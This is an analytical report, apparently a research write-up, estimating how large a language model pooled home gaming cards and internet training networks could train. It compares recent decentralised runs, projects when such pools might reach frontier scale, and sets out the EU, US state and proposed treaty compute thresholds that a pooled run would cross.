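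Distance mattered more than bandwidth once a connection met the minimum. The nodes with the longest delays processed about 40% less than those with the shortest, partly because their cards were slower. But the minimum would exclude many homes. Avraham and colleagues calculate that a node may need to send and receive at least 113 megabits per second at busy moments, about twice the average American upload speed. In their tests, more exchanges failed at 50 and 100 megabits per second than at 200.

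Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join, more than the company could accept, and only 208 got in, usually after several hours of trying. Still, 612 is only about 0.015% of the roughly four million home cards with 24 GB or more. Interest was probably higher than that, because the memory and connection requirements ruled out many owners, and others may have seen that the run was full and not applied.

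The quality of Pluralis-8B is less certain than the throughput. Its training loss ended at 2.41 after 60,000 steps. A central run that lasted only 27,000 steps had a slightly lower loss at the same point in training. That run used the same compression and infrequent averaging, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable nodes but not any harm from those methods. In a shorter test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss matched that of a central run.

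Pluralis also ended the run well before the end of its learning-rate schedule. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to a model as training goes on, which improves the final result. The schedule covered 154,900 steps, or 1.3 trillion tokens, but Pluralis stopped at 500 billion. The adjustments were then still at more than 60% of their maximum size, so the same data and hardware could probably have produced a better model.

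The run depended heavily on Pluralis, whose nodes did all the averaging and whose servers controlled who could join and saved copies of the model. Pluralis says its design keeps any one party from holding the complete model, but in this run the company had nodes in every group and could have assembled the whole model.

### 0G's 107-billion-parameter model

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes Covenant-72B's record. In a March 2026 press release, it claims that it trained a larger model, DiLoCoX-107B, with the telecommunications company China Mobile in July 2025. It says that the nodes were connected at 1 gigabit per second and that the method communicated 357 times more efficiently than ordinary training.

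A model's parameter count is little evidence of how much it was trained. Software can load a 107-billion-parameter model and train it for a few hundred steps as a speed test, which is useful engineering but wouldn't produce a capable model. Compute-optimal training at that size needs about 2.1 trillion tokens and 1.4e24 FLOP, almost three times the compute used for Covenant-72B. The release doesn't include the number of tokens, the training time or any test results, so it doesn't establish that 0G did anything close to that much training.

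The claim also has little bearing on home computers. The release mentions no volunteers or gaming cards, and the 1 gigabit per second it calls "standard consumer bandwidth" is about 17 times the typical home upload speed. 0G Labs began training the model again in March 2026 and promised to publish the data, the results and the finished parameters. These would show how far the training went, but the 2025 run can't be counted as having produced a finished model of known quality.

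### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT, a small volunteer project, is much closer to the original idea of lending a home computer. It had 8 contributors in 3 countries when it attracted public attention in December 2026. Its server then failed under the load of new users.

CrowdGPT's first model is far smaller than the others. The project's description of it, *Crowd-v1*, lists 657,787,392 parameters in one place and about 502 million in another. The larger number matches the listed layers and vocabulary. The smaller one fits the stated file sizes and is probably left over from an earlier version. In August 2026 the parameters were still random numbers, so the published model had not yet been trained.

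Eight contributors could still train a model this small. Training would take about 13 billion tokens and 5e19 FLOP, which eight average gaming cards, available 60% of the time at 20% utilisation, could complete in about 16 days if the server kept working.

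## Working out the largest model under different assumptions

Under central assumptions, a pool with as many graphics cards as Folding@home had at its pandemic peak could produce a model about as good as one with 100 billion parameters trained in a data centre. A pool the size of Pearl's mining network could match a model with about 180 billion parameters, and a tenth of the world's gaming cards could match one with about 510 billion. All three figures apply only if the cards have enough memory, which ordinary gaming cards probably don't. These results and those below are new calculations based on the earlier estimates, and nobody has tested a pool of this kind.

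### Five pools

Each pool runs for 100 days. Unless stated otherwise, its cards average 40 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, are available 60% of the time and turn 20% of their peak speed into useful work. A chain of eight cards holds each copy of the model. The penalty rises by Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in copies, which is the same as copies^0.195. Long rounds and compression add another third:

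Distribution penalty = 1.33 × copies^0.195

Two pools need different inputs. Salad accepts Nvidia cards from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 5090, plus some AMD models, so the estimate for its fleet uses 50 TFLOP/s per card, roughly the average for desktop RTX cards on Steam. Pearl's hash rate reflects only cards that are running, so it does not need to be reduced for availability.

| Pool | Raw FLOP | After utilisation | Penalty | After penalty | Compute-optimal size | Nearest yardstick |
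|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad's daily fleet, 16,000 cards | 4.1e24 | 8.3e23 | 5.3 | 1.6e23 | 36 billion | Llama-2-7B (1.9 times its compute) |
| Folding@home's peak, hardware of 2020 | 2.1e25 as announced | 1.6e24 | 9.3 | 1.7e23 | 38 billion | Llama-2-7B (2.1 times) |
| The same 280,000 GPUs, but today's cards | 5.8e25 | 1.2e25 | 9.3 | 1.3e24 | 100 billion | Llama-2-70B (1.5 times) |
| Pearl's network, May 2026 | 2.0e26 | 3.9e25 | 10.5 | 3.7e24 | 180 billion | DeepSeek-V3 (1.1 times) |
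| 1% of gaming cards, 1.5 million | 3.1e26 | 6.2e25 | 13 | 4.8e24 | 200 billion | DeepSeek-V3 (1.5 times) |
| 10% of gaming cards, 15 million | 3.1e27 | 6.2e26 | 20 | 3.1e25 | 510 billion | Llama 3.1-405B (0.8 times) |

The size column gives the size of the single-site model that would perform as well as the pool's model. The pool's model would have more parameters. For example, the 1% pool would use 6.2e25 FLOP to match a data centre using 4.8e24. At 20 tokens per parameter, the pool would train a 720-billion-parameter model that was no better than a single-site model with 200 billion.

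A data centre could do the same work with far fewer chips. At 40% utilisation, about 9,000 H100s in one building would match the 15 million cards in the last row, and fewer than 50 would match Salad's fleet. Trend Hunter's *Salad.com Turned 400 Million Idle Gaming PCs Into an AI Cloud* (2026) puts that fleet at 60,000 daily cards, but even that many could only train a model with about 60 billion parameters.

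### Folding@home as a training run

Folding@home's announced peak of 2.43e18 FLOP/s, sustained for 100 days, comes to 2.1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from this figure that such a network could manage a training run on the scale of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, but most of the 2.1e25 operations would not have counted towards training.

| Step | FLOP left over 100 days |
|---|---|
| Announced rate | 2.1e25 |
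| Native operations only | 1.0e25 |
| Only GPUs seen in the last three days, at 1.672 TFLOP/s each | 4.0e24 |
| Cards available 60% of the time | 2.4e24 |
| Time lost to exchanges, departures, late work and checking | 1.6e24 |
| Penalty of 9.3 | 1.7e23 |

The second line removes the extra operations that the project credited to GPUs for complicated functions. The third removes machines that had probably left, along with ordinary processors, which are too slow to help much with training. It also uses the conservative speed the project's scientists assumed for each GPU. That speed already allows for cards running below their peak, so the fifth line deducts only the losses from pooling the machines. The final figure is about 1/120 of the announced one.

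Modern cards would do much better, partly because they are faster and partly because training uses tensor cores, circuits that protein simulations mostly left idle. According to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 2080, a gaming card from 2018, performs 10.6 TFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its tensor cores perform 42.4 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, so the card is four times as fast at the kind of calculation training needs. Many of the cards in Folding@home were older and had no tensor cores.

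Today's average card has a peak speed of 40 TFLOP/s and runs at 30% of that while computing, so it does 12 TFLOP/s of useful work. This is seven times the speed assumed for a GPU in 2020, and it raises the total compute from 1.7e23 to 1.3e24 FLOP. The same number of volunteers could now train a model equivalent to one with 100 billion parameters, up from 38 billion, if their cards could hold it.

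### Pearl as a training run

Basu converts Pearl's hash rate into 320,000 RTX 3090s. Nvidia rates that card at 71.2 TFLOP/s for 16-bit training arithmetic, without the doubling for sparse calculations. At 30% utilisation, the network could perform

320,000 × 71.2e12 × 0.3 × 8.64e6 ≈ 5.9e25 FLOP

in 100 days, close to the unconfirmed estimate for GPT-5. At the 20% that is more realistic for home computers, the total is 3.9e25. The penalty of 10.5 reduces this to 3.7e24, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

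A gaming card's hash rate is a good guide to its training speed, even though Pearl's miners multiply 8-bit whole numbers and training uses 16-bit arithmetic. In Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 4090 is 2.3 times as fast as an RTX 3090 at both, and an RTX 5090 is 2.9 times as fast at both. An H100 is about 7 times as fast as an RTX 3090 at 8 bits but 14 times as fast at 16, so the conversion from hash rate understates the training speed of data-centre chips by half. These chips supplied perhaps 15% of the hash rate in Basu's sample, so correcting for this would raise the total by about 15%.

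If the network consisted of 160,000 faster cards instead of 320,000 RTX 3090s, there would be half as many copies and the result would rise to 4.3e24 FLOP.

The price is a bigger obstacle. At the end of May, Pearl was paying miners $1.63 million a day, so a training project that had to match those payments would spend $163 million in 100 days. About 1,100 H100s in a data centre could train an equally good model in the same time, and at $2.40 an hour each they would cost just over $6 million.

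### How many cards a frontier run would take

Training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP, the most of any run with a published estimate. The table shows how many 40 TFLOP/s cards would be needed to match that in 100 days.

| Assumptions | Cards needed | Share of 150 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30% utilisation, running without pause | 4.8 million | 3% |
| The same, available half the time | 9.6 million | 6% |
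| The same, with a sixfold penalty | 58 million | 39% |
| Central values, with a penalty that grows with the pool | 480 million | 320% |

The first row requires less than a third as many cards as mined Ethereum in 2022, which makes the task look feasible. The third row requires about four times as many as mined Ethereum. But the sixfold penalty is for a pool of 10,000 nodes, and 58 million cards available half the time would mean 29 million running at once. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, even all the desktop gaming cards in the world would not be enough.

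Smaller targets are more realistic. With the central values, about 0.9 million cards could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute, and about 9 million could match GPT-4's.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the 1% pool, which matches a single-site model with 200 billion parameters, and changes one input at a time. The last column shows how many times more compute the pool delivers at the favourable end of each input's range than at the unfavourable end.

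| Input | Unfavourable, central, favourable | Size at each end | Range in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 0.02%, 1%, 10% | 42 and 510 billion | 150 times |
| Distribution penalty | 31, 13, 3.6 | 130 and 380 billion | 9 times |
| Utilisation | 5%, 20%, 32% | 100 and 250 billion | 6 times |
| Length of the run | 50, 100, 260 days | 140 and 320 billion | 5 times |
| Availability | 25%, 60%, 80% | 140 and 230 billion | 2.6 times |
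| Cards in existence | 100, 150, 230 million | 170 and 240 billion | 2 times |
| Average speed | 30, 40, 50 TFLOP/s | 170 and 220 billion | 1.7 times |

Participation affects the size of the largest model far more than any other assumption. It could range from that of an ordinary volunteer project to a fleet the size of Ethereum's, and no improvement in training methods would make up for the difference. Errors in the number of cards or their average speed would change the model's size by less than a fifth.

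The penalty comes second, and its range is the least certain. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight copies, while the 1% pool would have about 112,000. In Rahman's simulations of pools of data-centre chips, diverging copies waste between 10% and 85% of the compute, but those simulations also go far beyond the experiments. The penalty can disappear with very few copies. Charles and colleagues measured a slightly lower loss with two copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model than with ordinary training.

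The high value for availability, about 80% of the day, comes from Product Hunt's *SaladCloud*, a listing in which Salad claims that more than 100 million AI-capable GPUs are unused for 18 to 20 hours a day. A GPU also counts as unused when its computer is switched off, so 80% is close to the most a pool could get. The low value, six hours a day, is a guess for owners who turn their computers off at night.

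The inputs also affect one another. Higher pay would raise participation, mostly among owners of fast cards, while a mass appeal to volunteers would bring in more slow cards. Because every extra card adds to the penalty, doubling the number of cards raises compute by only 75% and model size by 32%.

### Assumptions that conflict

The first table's estimates for the largest pools rely on assumptions that can't all be true. The penalty assumes chains of eight cards, but eight ordinary gaming cards can't hold the models that these pools have the compute to train. With the 6-byte method, a 12 GB card can hold 1.5 billion parameters, so a chain of eight can hold 12 billion. The 1% pool would need a chain of 480 such cards to hold its 720-billion-parameter model.

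If the pool kept the short chains, it would have to train a 12-billion-parameter model on about 860 trillion tokens to use all its compute. Rahman notes that even tens of trillions of different tokens would be more than developers have gathered from the open web. Repeating the text would help less and less. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also points out that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter assumes the model sees each token only once.

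Longer chains would solve the memory problem but lose quality at every link. The central estimate is that a chain of eight cards keeps 80% of the compute's value, a loss of about 3% per link. At that rate, a chain of 26 would keep 45% of the value and a chain of 480 almost none. The chain of 480 would also lose a card every 38 seconds if owners stayed connected for five hours on average, and a spare would have to take over each time.

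The answer depends heavily on whether nodes can compress activations without losing quality. If they can, chains of 480 nodes would leave the 1% pool with fewer than 2,000 copies of the model instead of 112,000. This would cut the penalty from 13 to below 5, and the pool could train the equivalent of a single-site model with about 330 billion parameters. If nodes can't compress activations this way, the first table's estimate of 200 billion parameters is too high for a pool of ordinary cards.

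A pool of large-memory cards is a reasonable compromise. Suppose 40,000 people joined, or 1% of the roughly four million who own cards with 24 GB or more, and their cards averaged 125 TFLOP/s. At the same availability and utilisation, the pool would perform 5.2e24 FLOP. Chains of 26 cards could each hold a 78-billion-parameter model, and the pool could train it on 11 trillion tokens, about seven times the compute-optimal number.

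| Step | FLOP left |
|---|---|
| After utilisation | 5.2e24 |
| Long rounds and compressed updates, 94% kept | 4.9e24 |
| Compressed activations, 45% kept | 2.2e24 |
| Penalty of 3.8 for about 920 copies | 5.8e23 |
| Overtraining, 63% kept | 3.7e23 |

The result would match a compute-optimal single-site model with about 55 billion parameters. That is equivalent to training with two thirds of the compute used for K2, the older model that Covenant-72B roughly matched. Even this pool is optimistic for volunteers, since its 1% participation rate is ten times the upper estimate for a single well-known project.

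Batch size is another problem for the 10% pool, which would have more than 1.1 million copies in chains of eight. If each copy processed one text of 2,048 tokens per step, the batch would be 2.3 billion tokens, 37 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A batch that large would probably waste much of the extra text, because the best batch size grows much more slowly than the number of copies.

Idle data-centre chips avoid many of these problems. If 1% of the 8 million H100-equivalents outside the five largest developers were free, those 80,000 chips could form 10,000 nodes of eight. At Covenant-72B's utilisation of 22% and a penalty of 6.4, the pool would deliver 2.4e25 FLOP, about three quarters as much as 15 million gaming cards. Each node could hold about 80 billion parameters with the 6-byte method. Models with several hundred billion parameters would still need chains, but only of a few nodes.

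### Mixture-of-experts models

A pool could train a model with many more parameters if the model were a mixture of experts. Pearl's network would have enough compute to match DeepSeek-V3, which has almost four times as many parameters as the 180-billion-parameter dense model in the first table.

However, the cards still have to store every parameter, including the inactive ones. A dense model with 37 billion parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token, would fit on 13 cards with 24 GB each, while DeepSeek-V3 itself would need about 224. The updates would also be 18 times larger, because the nodes would have to exchange changes to all the experts. A mixture of experts saves computing power but needs more memory and bandwidth, which home computers lack.

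Nodes can reduce these demands by holding only some of the experts. Epoch AI lists two methods that do this, Learning@home (2020) and SPES (2025). Each token then has to travel to the nodes that hold the right experts, so slow or missing nodes could delay the others. Charles and colleagues measured the penalty only on dense models, and it may differ for models whose experts train on separate machines.

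### Longer runs

Running the pool for longer is more effective than adding cards, because it doesn't create more copies. Doubling the length of a run doubles its compute and makes the compute-optimal model 41% larger.

But after a certain point it is better to start later with newer hardware and methods than to keep a long run going. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI to find that point:

Longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

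Each year, computing power per dollar grows 1.37-fold, the efficiency of training methods 3-fold and spending on frontier runs 3.5-fold. Converted to continuous growth rates, these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25 a year, and the formula gives a limit of about 4.5 months. A volunteer project has no budget that grows 3.5-fold a year. Leaving out the spending term for this reason raises the limit to about 8.5 months, or 260 days.

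An eight-month run would give the 1% pool 2.6 times the compute and raise its equivalent model from 200 billion to about 320 billion parameters. The larger model would need about 1.6 times as much text and memory, and new owners would have to replace those who left during the run.

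## When internet training could match the leading laboratories

In December 2025, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs over the internet would reach the size of frontier runs around 2031 if past growth rates continued. He doesn't expect this to happen, because pools will probably run short of hardware first. In 2026, internet training has grown much more slowly than the trend he extrapolated.

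### The calculation

The projection has three inputs. Epoch AI found that the compute used by the largest internet runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. Compute for frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs such as Grok 4.

At these rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year (20 ÷ 5). The time until it closes is

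Years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(internet growth ÷ frontier growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rounded inputs give ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4) = 5.0 years, while Epoch AI gives five and a half. Rounding probably explains the difference. Dividing Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP by the 2.9e23 used for Consilience 40B gives a gap of about 1,700, which would take 5.4 years to close.

The table starts from that gap at the end of 2025 and shows the year in which internet runs would catch up.

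| Yearly growth of internet runs | Frontier grows 3-fold | Frontier grows 5-fold | Frontier grows 7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 20-fold | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 14-fold | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 10-fold | 2032 | 2036 | 2046 |
| 7-fold | 2034 | 2048 | Never |

Small differences in the growth rates change the date a lot. For example, a 600,000-fold increase over 4.4 years is 20-fold a year, but over five full years it is only 14-fold a year, which moves the date from 2031 to 2033.

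These dates are when internet training could match the leading laboratories in FLOP. At the original growth rates, matching them in quality would take another 1.3 years with a sixfold distribution penalty, or 2.2 years with the 20-fold penalty estimated for 15 million gaming cards.

By 2031, a frontier run on this trend would take about 3e30 FLOP. That is more than 400 times what all the world's desktop gaming cards could do in 100 days at 60% availability and 20% utilisation, even before the penalty. Frontier runs may not get that large, since one would need around 800 million H100s.

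### A trend that started from almost nothing

The 20-fold rate comes from a few runs, and the first ones were tiny. Dividing Consilience 40B's compute by 600,000 gives about 5e17 FLOP for 2020, which one H100 can do in 20 minutes for less than a dollar at current rental prices.

Covenant-72B, the largest completed run, was far more expensive. In *Orion-100B*, a report by the start-up Macrocosmos on its own training system, Cruz gives a price of about $50 an hour for a node with eight B200s. At that price, Covenant-72B's roughly 80 days of computing would have cost about $1.6 million. Increasing spending on a training run another millionfold would be much harder than increasing it from a dollar to a million dollars.

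The next table extends the 20-fold trend from Covenant-72B's release in March 2026. It assumes 100-day runs on similar nodes with the same utilisation and rent.

| End of | Compute on trend (FLOP) | Eight-chip nodes needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5e24 | 150 | $18 million |
| 2027 | 1e26 | 3,000 | $360 million |
| 2028 | 2e27 | 60,000 | $7 billion |

Cheaper chips would lower these costs somewhat, but hardware improves by much less than a factor of 20 a year. A well-funded start-up could afford the cost in the first row. The last row would require almost half a million B200s, which together have about as much computing power as Anthropic's fleet had at the end of 2025.

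### How large pools could become

To find a limit on this growth, Epoch AI looked at the world's stock of AI chips, the largest volunteer project and the largest cryptocurrency.

The stock of AI chips is by far the largest of these. Epoch AI counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents, while the largest data centres have about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. If a significant share were idle for long periods, a pool could in theory be larger than any single site. But Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that pools could use more than a fraction of the stock, and high rental prices in 2026 suggest that few chips are idle.

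Folding@home's announced peak provides the low estimate, the 2e25 FLOP of which less than a hundredth would have been useful for training.

The high estimate is based on the cost of Bitcoin's mining capacity. Epoch AI used figures from the mining company IREN, which put the cost of one exahash per second at $30 million, with about $19 million for the machines and $11 million for 15 megawatts of power and buildings. Bitcoin's 943 exahashes per second would therefore cost about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity, enough for a training run of 3e27 FLOP.

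This comparison measures money rather than usable computers. Bitcoin machines, which can't train a model, account for almost two thirds of the $28 billion. To reach the high estimate, investors would have to buy $30 billion of new AI hardware. The resulting pool could have many owners, but it would not consist of idle home computers.

Ethereum is a better guide than Bitcoin to how much graphics-card computing power a cryptocurrency can attract. The cards that mined it had the combined peak computing power of about 375,000 H100s. At 20% utilisation, they could have performed 6.5e26 FLOP in 100 days. A 20-fold penalty would have reduced that to about 3e25, which is close to the Folding@home figure and a hundredth of the Bitcoin figure.

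From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the largest pools could grow 30 to 3,000 times in computing power and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times the compute used so far. The first range fits a current network of about 1e17 FLOP/s, which is close to what Covenant-72B's nodes actually achieved. Starting from the 9e17 FLOP/s that Epoch AI gives for that network, the pools could grow only about 3 to 330 times.

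Epoch AI also says the fast growth could last another three to six years, which seems too long. At 20-fold a year, compute grows 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. Epoch AI gets the longer period by using the rate at which the gap narrows, fourfold a year, which would be correct only if the limits rose fivefold a year.

Either way, the conclusion that pools probably won't reach the frontier this decade seems right. A pool growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's size would reach the Bitcoin-sized limit of 3e27 FLOP in early 2029. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about 50 times larger than that limit by then.

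### How the projection has held up in 2026

Since Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1 in late 2024, the compute used in the largest internet training run has grown about fivefold a year rather than 20-fold. Covenant-72B used 4.8e23 FLOP, 8 times as much as INTELLECT-1 and 1.7 times as much as Consilience 40B. Epoch AI's growth rate for frontier models is also fivefold a year.

Even that may be generous, because Covenant-72B was largely a 2025 project. It started on 12 September 2025, according to *checkpoint one*, a progress report from Templar Research, the team behind the run. The Epoch AI projection already mentions the run. The team planned to use at least 1.2 trillion tokens and ended with about 1.1 trillion. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates and 16.9 had them accepted, so accepting every update would have raised the computing power by less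 than half.

No developer appears to have completed a larger run since. Pluralis-8B, trained in May and June 2026, used a fifteenth as much compute. If 0G Labs completes compute-optimal training of its 107-billion-parameter model, the run would take 1.4e24 FLOP. That would be a record, but well below the 5e24 FLOP that the trend implies for the end of 2026.

Other announced models are large but have had little or no training. Orion-100B, which Macrocosmos calls the largest internet pre-training run, has 100 billion parameters, but Cruz reports that training stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used about 6.6e20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. At its average speed, the system would need more than eight years to process the 2 trillion tokens that are compute-optimal for a model this size.

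Orion-100B is more useful as a test of splitting a model across machines. The company spread each copy of the model over 16 single A100s in different data centres and compressed the activations 64-fold. The system trained about 65% as fast as chips in one place would have. This is encouraging, because home graphics cards would have to be linked in long chains. But the median upload speed in the test was 856 megabits per second, about 14 times that of a typical home. The run was also far too short to show whether compression reduces a finished model's quality.

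BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on Bittensor, the blockchain that hosted Covenant-72B, without the people who built the original system. Training a dense model of that size compute-optimally would take about 1.2e26 FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B. So far, the network has produced a 10-billion-parameter model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, through a competition to improve the model.

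Its planned successor has 110 billion parameters but uses only 7.3 billion for each token, so even training it on as many tokens as Covenant-72B would take only a tenth of Covenant-72B's compute. The initial version, described in greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, is untrained, and its parameters are random numbers.

Growth in the largest training runs is harder to check for 2026, because Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest run with a published estimate. If informal guesses of 1e27 FLOP for early 2026 are right, the largest runs doubled in about eight months, which is slower than fivefold a year. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and if the largest sites grew at the same rate in 2026, they would have about 900,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

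The gap between internet training and the leading laboratories therefore seems to have widened. Covenant-72B used about 2,000 times less compute than a 1e27 FLOP run and 5,000 times less than the 2.5e27 FLOP that fivefold annual growth implies for mid-2026. If internet training returned to 20-fold annual growth at the end of 2026, it would catch up in 2032 or 2033, one to two years later than first projected. A single large run could narrow the gap quickly if someone funded it.

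### What others expect

The most optimistic forecasts come from companies that build these networks. Long, writing for Pluralis in 2024, argued that pools could assemble several orders of magnitude more computing power than any company. He conceded that volunteers had never come close to that scale, and based his case on paid networks such as Bitcoin, which drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. That is roughly 70 times the 240 megawatts needed for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024.

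Bitcoin's network looks much larger when measured by power use than by cost. IREN's figures imply that Bitcoin mining equipment costs about $2 per watt, while an AI data centre costs about $30 per watt. An AI network that drew 17 gigawatts would therefore cost around $500 billion. Pluralis's own run two years later peaked at the computing power of only about 40 H100s.

Gensyn also expects paid networks to become several times larger than the largest AI clusters. It says Ethereum used 70 terawatt-hours a year at its peak, an average of 8 gigawatts, which is more than twice McDonald's estimate of Ethereum's peak power use. But Gensyn acknowledges that training has different requirements from mining. It also warns against paying for more computing power than anyone wants to use, which Pearl went on to do.

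The crypto investor Jake Brukhman, whom Long thanks for comments on his essay, is even more confident. In Fair Observer in July 2026, he wrote that the gap would close and only the timing was in question. He cites the fourfold difference in growth rates from Epoch AI, but not its conclusion that hardware will probably run short. He also points out that Google DeepMind is developing methods for scattered training. Epoch AI says the reason for that research is that the methods help large companies reuse older chips and cope with failures. It expects these companies to keep building data centres because data centres are more efficient.

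Brukhman's stronger argument is about specialised models and doesn't depend on a pool matching the frontier. Researchers in biology, materials science or mathematics may need a model for only one field, and training one takes far less compute than training a frontier model. Long similarly expects small, useful models to attract the first participants, whose machines could later work on something larger.

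Sceptics doubt that these machines are suited to training. Cruz recalls a debate in San Francisco in which a leading researcher compared pre-training on scattered machines to "fighting gravity". Some companies that want to use gaming cards, such as FAR Labs and Evolving Edge, have chosen inference instead. They have a commercial interest in that choice, but it fits the hardware well. Macrocosmos is committed to training, but even its plan leaves home cards to the last of four steps, after mixed hardware, interruptible rentals and open participation.

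### Matching older models

A pool could match the abilities of past frontier models long before it matched the compute used to train current ones. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) says people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but it might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with such projects, but the test scores support his assessment.

Open models that run on one gaming card are much closer to the frontier. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed it by 6 to 12 months. It drew trend lines through the scores of the best small models and the best models of any size, and measured the average time between the lines. The lag was about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, 6 months on a combined index and 12 months in a ranking based on users' votes. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model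 that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 53 on the index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

The true lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Epoch AI also assumed fairly short conversations, and long answers leave less memory for the model.

These results are for running a model on a gaming card, not training one. Running a model at 4 bits per number takes about 0.54 bytes of memory per parameter, while ordinary training takes about 16. The difference in compute is far greater. A 10,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model takes 6.4e14 FLOP, while training that model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.9e24. An RTX 5090 at 30% utilisation would take almost a thousand years to do that training.

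The short lag therefore depends on companies that train models in data centres and then give them away. Some small models also learn from the answers of larger ones, a technique called distillation. A pool can also build on a free model, as Prime Intellect did when it started INTELLECT-2 from an Alibaba model. But the supply of free models may shrink. Fair Observer reports that Alibaba has released three closed models in a row.

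For a model that a pool trains from scratch, the lag can be estimated from the compute gap. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple the value of each FLOP, then

Years behind = ln(gap) ÷ ln(5 × 3)

For Covenant-72B's gap of about 2,000, this gives a lag of 2.8 years, which puts the model level with the frontier of mid-2023. The calculation assumes equally good methods and no penalty from distributed training, so the real lag should be longer. Lidin and colleagues report that the chat version scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 2 from July 2023 scored 49%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from April 2024 scored 41%. The testing conditions may have differed, but a lag of around three years seems about right.

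If pools grew only as fast as the frontier, they would stay about three years behind. But a pool of home computers would eventually run out of new owners to recruit. With a fixed amount of compute, it would fall another seven months behind every year, even though better methods would still improve its models.

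## Which legal and proposed thresholds a pooled run would cross

A pool can come under AI law even if it is well behind the leading laboratories. Covenant-72B trails them by about three years, but its training used almost five times the compute at which the European Union starts to treat a language model as "general-purpose". In 100 days, about 240,000 average gaming cards could reach the EU's higher threshold, and about 2.4 million could reach the threshold that California and New York use. The strictest proposed treaty, read literally, would rule out a pool of 54 RTX 4090s.

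### The laws

The EU's AI Act sets the higher of its two thresholds, 1e25 FLOP, in the law itself. If a model is trained with more compute than that, the Act presumes that it is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider, roughly the person or organisation that releases the model, must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

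The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The figure is indicative. A model below it can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, and a specialised model above it may not count.

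The Commission first proposed a threshold of 1e22 FLOP, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. It raised the threshold to 1e23 because its examples of models below that figure were research projects by non-commercial groups. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B both fall between the two figures.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement with fines. Providers who publish a model's parameters under a free licence and don't charge for it are exempt from most of the documentation duties. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, and the exemption does not cover models at the systemic-risk level.

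California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 1e26 FLOP. They must all publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. A 2023 federal order required developers to report runs above 1e26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

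### The treaty proposals

Several groups want an international agreement that would limit or ban large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four set numerical thresholds. The strictest of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers AI far smarter than humans a threat to human survival. The other three are a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

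| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Hardware limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1e24 FLOP (1e23 for post-training) | 1e22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1e25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 1e27 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP | Licence above 1e17 FLOP/s, ban above 1e19 |
| Aguirre | 1e27 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP | Licence above 1e18 FLOP/s, ban above 1e20 |

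At 16-bit precision, 1e17 FLOP/s is the peak speed of about 100 H100s, and 1e20 FLOP/s is the peak speed of about 100,000. No government has adopted any of these proposals, and Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for theirs.

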